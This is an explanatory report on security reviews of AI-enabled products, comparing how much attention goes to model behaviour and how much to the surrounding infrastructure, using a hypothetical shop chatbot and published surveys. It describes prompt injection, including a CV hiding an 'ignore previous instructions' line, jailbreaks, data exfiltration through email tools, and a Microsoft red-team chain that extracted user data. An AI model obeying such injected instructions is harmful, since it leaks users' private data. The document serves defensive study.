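# Security review of AI-enabled products: how attention is divided between the model and the systems around it

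## What does a security review of an AI-enabled product cover?

A security review is an organised check of software for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Reviews happen before and after release, and they range from an afternoon spent studying an architecture diagram to an attempted break-in by a hired team. An AI-enabled product is software in which a machine-learning model, usually a language model, does part of the work for the user, such as a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries or a tool that ranks job applicants. Most of such a product is ordinary software: web pages, databases, login systems, the APIs (application programming interfaces) that programs use to call one another, and the admin pages that staff use to run the product.

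Reviews become difficult when people treat "the AI" as one component, according to the *AI Security Overview*, an open guide from the AI Exchange run by OWASP, a software security non-profit. Findings about a model do not automatically apply to the application, document search or tools around it. A customer that rents the model from a supplier is still responsible for the security of its own application, prompts, retrieved data, user identities and tool permissions.

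A security review of an AI-enabled product covers model behaviour and surrounding infrastructure. Model behaviour is what the model outputs or does in response to its input, including when someone manipulates it. Surrounding infrastructure is everything else in the product.

### One request, from the web page to the admin page

A hypothetical online furniture shop has a customer-service assistant that looks up orders. The shop rents its language model and built the rest itself. A customer, Maya, opens the help page and asks where order 48213 is and whether she can still return it.

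The help page runs in Maya's browser, so she can read everything in it. If a developer puts the shop's secret key for the model supplier in the page's code, any visitor can copy the key and run up the shop's bill.

Maya then logs in. Authentication is the check on who is making a request: she types her password and a code from her phone, and the server accepts that she is Maya. It gives her browser a token, a string of characters that the browser sends with each later request so that she need not log in again. Anyone who steals the token can act as Maya until it expires, and if the shop never set an expiry date, that could be a long time. (The word has a second, unrelated meaning. Language models process text in small pieces, and engineers call those tokens too.)

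Her question now goes to the shop's API. Authorisation is the check on whether a party may do what it asks. Maya may read order 48213, which is hers, but not order 48214, which belongs to someone else. If the developers forgot that check, she can change the number in the request and receive a stranger's name and address, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The login still works in this case, so authentication and authorisation need separate tests. Security engineers call the line between the public internet and the shop's private network a trust boundary. Calls across such a boundary often need both checks, according to teaching material from Tufts University, and the receiving side may have to treat the incoming data as untrusted.

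Before the model gets the question, the shop's software looks for documents that might help answer it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and the OWASP AI Exchange splits it into five stages, each with its own trust boundary. The software collects documents, cuts them into chunks and indexes them, fetches the chunks that best match Maya's question, adds those to the model's input, and has the model write an answer. If an employee indexes a folder of supplier contracts along with the returns policy, a customer who asks may learn what the shop pays for its sofas.

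The software also adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that developers place before every conversation. The shop's system prompt might tell the model to be polite and to discuss only the current customer's orders. Customers do not normally see this text, but a determined customer can often get the model to repeat it, so they could obtain any password a developer had put there.

The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. Two kinds of manipulation matter here. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse, as when a user obtains instructions for a weapon by asking for them as dialogue in a play. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National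 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. Without touching the recruiter's system, a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. At the furniture shop, the hidden line could be in a product review.

To find the order, the model has to call a tool, which means writing a structured request that the shop's software carries out. A model that can act on other systems in this way is an agent. The usual worry at this step is a tool that can do more than the job needs, such as an order lookup that can also issue refunds.

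The tool queries the database. If the programmer built the query by pasting the order number into a database command, someone can carry out an SQL injection by supplying "48213 OR 1=1" instead of a number. The database will run the extra words as part of the command and return every order. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database never interprets the value as an instruction. The attack and the fix work the same way whether Maya typed the bad value or the model produced it.

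Maya doesn't see the last two steps. The shop logs each conversation for debugging, including any addresses and phone numbers customers typed. If the log is stored in a public cloud folder, those details are exposed even if the database is secure. Staff read the transcripts and edit the system prompt through an admin page, and if that page still has its default password, an outsider can do both.

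Most of these faults would remain if the shop replaced the model with a clerk at a keyboard. The example is invented, so it cannot show which faults are common, but it illustrates why Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* lists access control, network security and vulnerability management as essential "whether or not AI is involved".

### The kinds of review, and what each tends to miss

The earliest kind is design review, usually done together with threat modelling. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether the result is good enough. Developers and architects work through these, ideally with someone from security, before anyone writes much code, and produce a prioritised list of possible vulnerabilities. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice*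 describes this as probably the only stage at which a team sits back and asks what can go wrong. The design is still easy to change at this point. For instance, if it scatters authorisation decisions over many places, the architect can move them into one.

Threat modelling misses problems for two reasons. First, teams often work from a checklist such as STRIDE, which applies a fixed set of threat categories to each element of a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it may miss important design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. Second, developers make many smaller design decisions while coding, as OWASP's *The Web Security Testing Framework* points out, and a review of the diagram completed months earlier cannot have considered them.

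Code review comes during development. A security team or tester reads the source code against checklists, preferably after the developers have walked them through it. According to OWASP, this gives better returns for the time spent than any other method and depends least on the reviewer's skill. It should catch the furniture shop's missing authorisation check, but probably not the factory password on the admin page, because that is part of the server's setup. It also reveals little about the model, because nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will respond to a strange sentence.

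A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, ending in a list of findings. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines it by the use of "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Outside specialists often do the work, late in development or after deployment. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* tells public services to bring in a third party before a public beta or before using real user data, but not to rely on third-party testing alone. The UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* requires a test before the first release, at least once a year after that, and after any significant change of architecture.

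OWASP is much less favorable toward penetration testing than toward code review, calling it generally inefficient at finding bugs and too dependent on the tester's skill. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* compares it to a financial audit, in which auditors check whether the finance team's daily process for tracking money works. By that analogy, a company that buys one test a year and does no checking of its own lacks the routine work that the test is meant to assess.

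Scope is the other weak point. Under the government guidance, the scope should cover the whole system, not just the software. Its example is an attacker who persuades a contact centre to change the email address on someone's account, then uses the forgotten-password function to get in. An AI assistant that can edit account details could be tricked in the same way, and a tester who skips the assistant would miss this. But the guidance also requires a supplier's explicit consent before anyone tests the supplier's software. If a company rents its model, this requirement could easily leave the model out of the test.

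AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model, or of the product built on it, for security flaws, harmful output or both. Some large developers have their own teams for it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew on Microsoft's experience red teaming more than 100 generative AI products.

In published work, AI red teams and conventional ones seem to have opposite blind spots. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared the stages of testing in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional "cyber" red teams. Every AI paper included an attack on an AI component, and none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or conventional exploitation. None of the cyber papers recorded an attack on an AI component. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) likewise argues that current AI red teaming focuses mainly on flaws in individual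 models and overlooks the wider system. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what testers do for clients, so the division may be less clear in practice. The Microsoft team, for example, found an ordinary server flaw in an AI video product.

The bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a live product, comes last. It covers only what its rules allow and outsiders can reach, so an internal admin page may get no attention. Some people want separate bounty programmes for AI flaws, with their own rules. Sinha and colleagues think this is a mistake, since attackers do not care which kind of flaw they use. Separate programmes would also make it awkward to report an attack that starts by manipulating a model and ends in a customer database.

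### A case that falls on both sides of the line

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant reaches the database through a single account that can read every customer's orders. The only thing stopping one customer from seeing another's orders is the sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to discuss only the customer's own orders. An attacker signs up as an ordinary customer and sends a message that gets the model to ignore that sentence. The model then looks up other people's orders and prints their addresses in the chat.

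This is a failure of both model behaviour and authorisation. The model followed the wrong party's instructions, but the same message would have produced nothing if the lookup tool had run with the attacker's own permissions.

SQL injection can be prevented because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model makes no such distinction. David C explains that there is "only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be fully preventable, although training and filters can make an attack harder. David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. If the model will always be confusable, the realistic course is to limit what it can reach. The damage to plan for is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's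 tools. The OWASP AI Exchange similarly recommends enforcing access control in the architecture, outside the model.

So the attack came in through the model, and the infrastructure determined the size of the loss. A review should record both. If the finding is recorded only as "prompt injection", it will probably go to whoever maintains the model, who cannot fix the database account. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to sorting threats by type of attack for this reason, since a designer cannot tell from the label which component is weak or where to put the control.

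Prompt injection can leak data even when access controls work correctly. Suppose the lookup tool now has only Maya's permissions, but the assistant can also send email. An attacker plants an instruction in a product review, and the assistant retrieves the review while helping Maya and emails her order history to the attacker. Every permission check passes because Maya may read her own orders. The OWASP AI Exchange calls the ingredients of such a leak the "lethal trifecta": text that an attacker controls, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out. Removing the email tool would stop this attack, but some products need all three. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

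### AI features, AI-written code and AI-assisted attacks

Everything so far concerns a product that contains AI. People often use "AI security" for two other subjects as well, and the evidence for one of the three does not apply to the others.

AI-written code is code that a model produced for a programmer. If a coding assistant writes the furniture shop's order API and leaves out the authorisation check, the result is an ordinary IDOR that would exist even if the shop had no chatbot. In an AI-assisted attack, the intruder uses a model against a target that may itself contain no AI. The intruder might use it to write convincing emails to the shop's staff or to look for the missing check.

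Official guidance divides the subject somewhat differently. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft for the US standards institute NIST, separates securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting AI-enabled attacks. Customer service is one of its examples of the first area, and AI-written code has no area of its own. The draft was still not final after NIST held working sessions on it in April and May 2026. The project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile* (for "Super Intelligence"), lists those sessions as past and the status as "Reviewing Comments".

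A single incident can involve all of these, as when an attacker's AI agent finds a vulnerability in code that a model wrote for a chatbot. Confusing them does the most harm when people interpret statistics. A high rate of flaws in AI-written code reflects how programmers now work, and would apply to a payroll system as much as to the furniture shop's assistant. A rise in AI-assisted attacks increases the risk to every product on the internet. Neither figure shows whether the flaws in AI-enabled products are mostly in the model or in the software around it.

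## How much attention goes to the model and how much to the rest?

Nobody has published a measurement of how security reviewers divide their time between a product's model and its surrounding infrastructure. Measuring this would require timesheets from many companies, with each hour assigned to a component. Some hours would be hard to assign, because a tester who uses a prompt injection to reach a customer database is testing both the model and the infrastructure.

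The available measures of how attention is divided are all indirect, and they disagree. They include how many organisations check AI tools at all, what one large red team has tested, and which flaws vendors let outsiders report. Surveys of what worries security staff, such as one by the testing company Cobalt, are weaker evidence because staff may not spend most of their time on what worries them most.

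### Whether anyone checks at all

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% in the 2025 edition. The 64% is made up of 40% whose organisations review their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations do so once.

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The earlier figure comes from 321 qualified respondents in autumn 2024, and the later one from 804 respondents in 92 countries a year later. Chance alone would not produce a 27-point gap between samples of that size. But neither sample was random, so a different mix of people could account for part of the change. The 2026 respondents included 316 heads of information security but also 105 chief executives, who may know that a process exists without knowing what it covers.

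The bigger problem for comparing components is that the World Economic Forum asked about "AI tools" as a whole. A company could answer yes because it tries jailbreaks on every new chatbot, checks which databases the chatbot can read, or emails the supplier a questionnaire. The question also covers any tool an organisation deploys, including a meeting transcriber it bought and any product it built. The clearest finding is that roughly a third of organisations answered no, meaning they have no process for checking either the model or the systems around it before deployment.

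### What Microsoft's red team looks for

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account from a single developer. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations (separate testing projects).

In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, the conventional search for flaws in software. For each year from 2021 to 2024, the paper charts the percentage of operations that looked for security flaws and the percentage that looked for "safety" problems, meaning harmful output such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Over this period the team increasingly tested for harmful output, but it also kept looking for ways to steal data, leak passwords or run an attacker's code on a server.

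This is partly a shift from infrastructure to the model, but the team's security category also includes prompt injection and other attacks on the model itself. An operation in which testers only typed hostile prompts into a chatbot would count as security work if they were after private data. The safety share therefore understates the attention to model behaviour, and the chart has no separate figure for infrastructure.

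The percentages for the early years may also be based on very few projects. The technology news site DIGIT, citing Microsoft's 2025 transparency report, reported that the team carried out 67 operations in 2024. If that count and the total of 80-odd use the same definition, the team probably carried out no more than a few dozen operations in the three years before, so a handful of projects could have changed the yearly percentages a lot.

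The work may also have moved to other staff. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of company-wide practices for building secure software, covers access control, logging and the identities of agents. If other staff handle those subjects, the AI red team can reasonably concentrate on harmful output. Its choice of targets is then poor evidence of how Microsoft as a whole divides its attention, and worse evidence about companies without such staff.

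The choice of products, however, suggests more attention to the systems around the model. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that only 24% of the products were models on their own. AI-powered apps and features made up 45%, plugins 16% and copilots (assistants inside other software) 15%. About three-quarters of the products therefore had ordinary software around the model, although a tester can examine such a product using only the chat window.

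Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against doing that. In their view, a test that ignores databases, input filters and cloud resources will probably miss important vulnerabilities. They describe one operation that went through the whole system:

- The testers used prompt injections, written in a language that is rare in training data, to find out which internal Python functions the product had.
- They planted another injection that got the model to write a script calling those functions.
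- They ran the script and extracted users' private data.

The paper's first and fifth case studies show how the two kinds of finding differ. In the first, the team tested a model that accepts images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the team wrote the same instructions on an image. The team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training, so fixing it is up to whoever trains the model.

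The fifth is the server flaw in the AI video product. The product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used free program for converting video files. That version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to internal addresses that the outsider cannot reach directly. An attacker could do this by uploading a specially made video file. Questioning the model would not have revealed the flaw, but a routine scan for outdated components might well have. A video site without any AI would have had the same problem.

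The case studies are there to illustrate lessons, so they do not show how often each kind of flaw turns up.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) states that the company's red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as the year before. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company also conducted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. That is roughly one red team operation for every 25 reviews, although the two periods overlap only partly and one operation can cover several products. The red team probably did not test most releases. In the ordinary reviews, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automatic process assigns the relevant requirements.

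This newer work covers a mix of subjects. Two parts of it concern model behaviour. Microsoft's central measurement programme emphasised psychological and social harm, help with cyberattacks, and unreliable output. The company also worked with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological and chemical weapons.

Microsoft introduced new threat modelling for agents, which covers the misuse of tools and agents gaining permissions they should not have. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on it. About 30% of the generative AI releases that the company assessed involved agents. This suggests that some attention is moving back towards permissions and access, though Microsoft is describing its own programme and chose what to include.

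### Has AI red teaming narrowed to the model?

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming is narrower than the practice it grew out of. Red teaming began with Prussian war games in the early 19th century, and the US National Security Agency was using it to test classified computer systems by the 1980s. A conventional red team may try to get into a building, deceive employees and move from one machine to another inside a network.

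Some of their best evidence is a definition they quote, which describes red teaming for language models as a process in which participants interact with the model to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. That definition excludes other parts of a product, such as the admin page. It is better evidence of how people use the term than of what a company's testers spend their time on.

Otherwise the evidence is thin. Majumdar and colleagues rely on other publications and did not count red teaming exercises or survey the people who run them. They cite the Microsoft paper for their claim that many current approaches concentrate too much on models and neglect production systems. But Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote only that organisations take many approaches, from security assessments with penetration testing to evaluations of only the generative AI features. They did not estimate how common each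 approach is, and their own team mostly tested whole products. Their experience is good evidence that narrow testing misses flaws, but much weaker evidence that most testing is narrow.

The comparison of published papers by Sinha and colleagues helps the argument more, but it is still only a count of papers.

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to take part in seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During development it would look at third-party code libraries and at who can modify the model files, and at retirement it would check what data remains in old backups. Some of this work concerns infrastructure, but much of it concerns governance, user behaviour and effects on society. A company could put a lot of effort into those areas and still have an order API that lacks an authorisation check.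 "The wider system" in their argument is therefore larger and vaguer than the databases and login pages around a model. Their advice to borrow from conventional security testing, including its standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, applies more directly to those components.

### What vendors accept from outsiders

Companies' published rules for outside researchers give nearly the opposite impression. A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how outsiders can report flaws and which flaws the company will accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from lists of AI products in nine categories by Gartner, a market research company, then searched bug bounty platforms, security contact files and the web. They left out companies that merely install a chatbot on their website.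 The latest policy changes they recorded were from August 2025.

Ninety-six of the vendors (36%) had no apparent way to report a flaw of any kind. Some of these companies may rely on their own staff or hired testers to find flaws. Another 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies, and 24% named only conventional flaws. The rest had policies too vague to classify, sometimes just an email address.

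A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did not mention AI in its policy but fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code through its agent. Only seven vendors refused AI reports outright.

Among the policies that did mention AI, Piao and colleagues counted which flaws each one accepted or excluded. Some of the counts were:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
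|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The first three rows belong to a group of flaws that the policies define by the security goal they violate, such as keeping one customer out of another's data. Vendors accepted these in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). The rate was 71% for prompt injection, 27% for jailbreaks and one in seven (14%) for hallucination, although the paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination. The counts are small enough that if one vendor changed its policy on jailbreaks, that rate would move by nine percentage points.

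Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that model behaviour gets all the attention. A researcher who finds a missing authorisation check in an AI product can expect the vendor to want the report, but often cannot expect the same for a jailbreak.

Bug bounty rewards do not strongly favour AI flaws. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for conventional flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None had a higher maximum reward for AI flaws than for conventional ones.

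Of the 140 mentions of AI-specific flaws in the vendors' policies, only 32 were defined by a security goal. The other 108 (77%) concerned attacks on models or the content that models generate. When vendors added wording about AI, they wrote mostly about the model, perhaps because their existing rules already covered ordinary software.

A company could exclude jailbreaks from its bug bounty and still have a large team working on them. Google says it rejects jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argued that model safety issues do not suit a bug bounty because nobody can fix them directly one at a time. Both companies have separate channels for some of these reports, and Anthropic has expanded its bounty to help improve its safeguards. Piao and colleagues did not examine red teaming or private bounty programmes,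 so they could not compare the bounty policies with the work inside each company.

Policies also differ by type of vendor. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The vendors that didn't mention them were typically makers of generative AI applications. Many of these vendors rent their model, so a report about its behaviour may concern something only the supplier can change. They can fix their own APIs and permissions, which gives them a practical reason to concentrate on those.

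### Why the incident counts do not settle it

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Security vulnerabilities and a lack of capability or robustness together made up 29%, and privacy breaches 11%. Taken at face value, this would mean that vendors pay too much attention to technical flaws and too little to what their models produce.

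But the incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that journalists, users and researchers submit, relying heavily on media reports. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the database favours newsworthy cases and can miss technical flaws because someone fixed them quietly or never detected the attacker. If a chatbot insults a customer, the customer can post a screenshot and a reporter can write about it. If the company leaves its chat logs in a public folder, it may close the folder without telling anyone, or never learn that the files were copied. Even when such a leak becomes public, people may regard it as an ordinary data breach and not submit it.

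Another difficulty is that the categories describe the type of risk, not the component at fault. If customers' addresses leaked from the furniture shop, that would be a breach of privacy whether the attacker used a prompt injection or found an open cloud folder. Dividing the 11% between model and infrastructure would therefore require going back to the individual cases.

The incident record also ends in December 2024. A chatbot without tools can embarrass its owner, but an agent can also issue a refund or email a customer's records to a stranger. As more products include agents, incidents from before 2025 become a worse guide to the damage that is possible. The record also mostly covers well-known companies, and OpenAI alone accounts for about a fifth of all company references. Businesses that rent a model and build everything else themselves are mostly absent, though they wrote nearly all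 the code in their products that could contain a flaw.

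## How does pressure to ship change what gets reviewed?

A deadline can shorten a whole security review, or it can change which parts of the product the reviewers look at. Suppose the furniture shop plans 100 hours of review for its assistant, with 50 on the model's behaviour and 50 on the order API, the admin page and the other infrastructure. The shop then brings the launch forward, which leaves 60 hours. An equal cut gives each half 30 hours. If the shop protects the model testing, the split might be 45 hours for the model and 15 for infrastructure. Infrastructure gets less review either way, but the shop could improve the unequal split just by reassigning people, while it would need more hours to improve the equal one.

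Interviews and surveys give good reason to think that deadlines weaken reviews. There is much less evidence that they move attention from infrastructure to the model. It could happen in at least six ways:

- Review comes last and has to fit into whatever time remains. Interviews support this.
- A compliance checklist sets the scope. Interviews support this too, though mostly for harmful output.
- The new component attracts the specialists. One survey is consistent with this.
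- Model, product and security teams each own a part, and nobody checks how the parts fit together. The evidence is indirect.
- Everyone assumes that the old platform has already had a review. This is conjecture.
- A pilot becomes the product without a second review. This is also conjecture.

### When review comes last

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) report the most detailed interviews, with 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or closely related work, including company employees, contractors, a product manager and university researchers. They recruited the first participants through social and professional networks, then asked them to suggest others. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year. They used two early interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

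The study is more about harm to users than about security. Every participant had handled harmful AI output. Ren and colleagues turned away two people who red teamed AI in textile factories, because their work dealt with faulty textiles rather than the effects of AI-generated content on users. The participants therefore probably did not check logins and databases at their companies.

Eleven participants said red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before release. Ren and colleagues describe this as treating red teaming as "the last pass". Acting on a serious finding at that point means redoing finished work, so managers have a reason to resist it. One contractor recalled the boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. The red team was also often the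 weaker side. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

Another contractor's team tested weather prediction software. The testers used it to generate fake disaster reports, which managers thought might work as social media promotion. The testers also got in through a back door and paused the weather sensors connected to the AI system. Leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. According to the contractor, the weakness was in the system's architecture and the defenders could not fix it.

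This is the most relevant case in the study because the red team had found a flaw in the surrounding infrastructure. Nobody had stopped the testers from examining it, but their finding met resistance when it threatened the product. Pressure can therefore affect which findings a company is willing to accept, as well as where its testers look.

Pressure to ship could favour whatever is quickest to fix. A week before launch, the furniture shop can add a sentence to the assistant's system prompt in minutes, but it might need a month to make the order lookup run with each customer's own permissions. The shop would be tempted to call the problem a prompt injection and add the sentence. The quickest fix isn't always to the model, though. Updating an old copy of a video converter is much faster than retraining a model.

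It is also unclear which component loses the most testing when review comes last. If AI red teaming is the final step, a tight deadline cuts into testing of the model but not into the code review and login tests, which have already happened. Read this way, Ren and colleagues' evidence counts against the idea that deadlines protect model testing.

For AI-written code, deadlines probably have the opposite effect and hurt the infrastructure. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them do security-relevant coding tasks with an AI assistant. None of those observed put a security requirement in their first prompt, even when they had just explained the relevant vulnerability in the interview. Bappy and colleagues conclude that security thinking moves from writing code to reviewing it, where time pressure can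 crowd it out. If a developer at the furniture shop asks only for "an endpoint that returns an order", the authorisation check depends on a reviewer noticing later that it is missing, which a deadline could make less likely.

The engineers worked on set tasks in sessions of about an hour and had no product to launch, so the study is better evidence that engineers postpone security than of what they drop when time runs out.

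### When a checklist sets the scope

Several of Ren and colleagues' participants did only the testing that regulations required. One worked on a social media platform's bot that comments on people's posts. Each of the team's four members checked a separate list of banned keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond those lists. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them.

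An engineer at an e-commerce company said it would not be the least compliant company, but "we'll aim to be the second least". The engineer reasoned that being the safest would make the product worse for customers, and that regulators were unlikely to single out one firm when violations were common.

This is the best evidence that something other than risk can steer testing towards the model. A search for banned words would never find a database that anyone can read. But the focus on the model came from what the regulator asked for, and a deadline makes it worse only if the team would have checked other things with more time. Different rules would steer testing differently. For example, the UK Health Security Agency's requirement for a yearly penetration test probably draws attention to conventional infrastructure.

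Testing for compliance is also common outside China. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports that 40% of organisations test mainly for compliance, while 53% take what Cobalt calls a programmatic approach, testing continuously according to risk. Cobalt sells penetration tests, so it has a commercial interest in the programmatic approach. The figures also don't show what is on the 40%'s compliance checklists.

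### Specialists, owners and leftovers

A new AI feature gives a company a reason to hire or assign people who know about AI, and they will naturally look at the AI. Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 650 chief information security officers (CISOs), and 78% said they had created dedicated security teams for AI agents. But an agent's permissions are part of its infrastructure, so these teams may spend much of their time on access control. The figure also doesn't show whether companies took the people on these teams away from other work.

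Split ownership is easiest to see in the furniture shop's order lookup. The people who maintain the model assume the product team has limited what the tool can read. The product team assumes the model will follow its instructions. The security team reviews whatever the other two submit. With plenty of time, someone might notice the gap, but in a rush each team checks its own part. The evidence that responsibility is divided comes from software in general. Checkmarx's *Nearly Half of Development Teams Now “Own” Application Security* (2025) states its main result in its title and is based on a survey of 200 CISOs. Developer ownership could reduce gaps if the developers who write a permission check are also responsible for testing it.

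No study seems to have tested whether teams skip an old platform because they assume someone reviewed it earlier. Skipping it is sometimes sensible, since a team with 60 hours should not spend 30 of them repeating last year's work. But an AI feature can undermine last year's conclusions. For example, an order API that only the shop's staff could reach when testers last examined it may now receive requests that any customer can influence through the chat. The assumption that someone had already reviewed the platform could explain the outdated video software that Microsoft's red team found in an AI product, but the published case study doesn't give the reason nobody had updated it.

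In a pilot, twenty employees trying out an assistant might reasonably share one password and use copied data. If they like it and the company opens it to customers, the shared password may still work. The forgotten test account on McHire, a hiring platform with a chatbot, is the kind of leftover one would expect. Requiring a new test when the architecture changes might not help, because a pilot can gain 10,000 users while its architecture stays the same.

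Pilots are common. Tricentis' *2026 Quality Transformation Report* (2026) found that 16% of organisations were piloting AI features with a limited group of customers. How many pilots go on to a full launch without another review is unknown.

### What the surveys asked about pressure

Much of the discussion of speed and security relies on surveys by companies that sell testing or security products. Tricentis sells software testing tools, and Checkmarx, which published *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026), sells code scanning. *The Trust Gap Behind the AI Coding Boom* (Benson, 2026) describes a survey for ProjectDiscovery, which sells an AI security tool. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes one result on speed. None of the four publications gives the exact wording of its survey question,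 so the last column follows the sponsors' summaries.

| Survey | Respondents | Result on pressure or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmarx, March 2026 | 2,350 CISOs, application security managers and developers in 14 countries | 95% of CISOs say that when a business deadline is at risk, they come under pressure to suppress or delay security issues that affect compliance |
| Tricentis, April 2026 | 2,501 senior IT decision-makers, investors, and quality and DevOps staff in six countries | 60% ship untested code; 32% cite leadership pressure and 30% too much code |
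| Benson, February and March 2026 | 200 security practitioners in North America and Western Europe | 38% are comfortably keeping up with the volume of code |
| Cobalt, published 2025 | 450 security leaders and practitioners | 52% of security leaders get pressure to support speed at the cost of security |

The Checkmarx figure is the most dramatic. Checkmarx attributes the 95% to CISOs, though some news coverage attributed it to everyone surveyed. A second Checkmarx announcement, *Just Launched*, adds that 47% felt the pressure frequently. Infosecurity Magazine's *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs, Report Finds* describes it as pressure to "deprioritize or delay reporting" of issues. A question that covers both ordinary management, such as moving a minor audit problem down the list, and misconduct, such as suppressing a finding, will get many yeses.

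Infosecurity Magazine also reports that 75% of respondents' organisations had knowingly deployed vulnerable code "as a result of this pressure". Checkmarx's release lists deadlines as only one of several reasons. While 27% said the code went out to meet a deadline, 30% thought other protections made up for the flaw, and 30% hoped nobody would find it. Another 27% said nobody detected the flaw until after deployment, which means they hadn't released it knowingly.

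The share that knowingly shipped vulnerable code was also down from 81% a year earlier, which fits poorly with the idea that pressure has risen steadily.

In a chart from Checkmarx's *The Future of Application Security in the Era of AI*, the share of respondents who often deploy vulnerable code rises from 14% where AI writes up to a fifth of production code to 47% where it writes more than four-fifths. Checkmarx presents AI code as multiplying the risk. An equally plausible explanation is that companies in a hurry both use more AI to write code and release more known flaws.

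Tricentis asked about untested code in general, not just code that affects security, so an untested change could be anything from a missing permission check to a misaligned button. It is also unclear whether the 32% who cited leadership pressure are a share of all respondents or only of those who ship untested code. If the latter, they make up about 19% of the sample. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* (2026) instead describes the 32% as the share of organisations that knowingly ship untested code.

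The year before, 63% shipped untested code, and the main reason given was accident. The reasons changed much more than the behaviour did, which could be because the answer options were different. The gap between executives and the people doing the tests may be more useful. Among chief executives and technology chiefs, 93% thought their testing covered the most critical risks, compared with 70% of quality and DevOps staff. Executives who think those risks are covered are less likely to move a launch date.

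All 200 respondents to ProjectDiscovery's survey said that engineering had sped up over the past year, and 66% named lower code review quality as a leading problem that AI-assisted coding had caused or made worse. Cybersecurity Dive reports that nearly 60% found reviewing harder, and that this was more of a problem at mid-sized companies than at large ones. Every respondent worked at an organization that uses AI to write code, so the survey cannot show how security teams are coping at organizations that don't.

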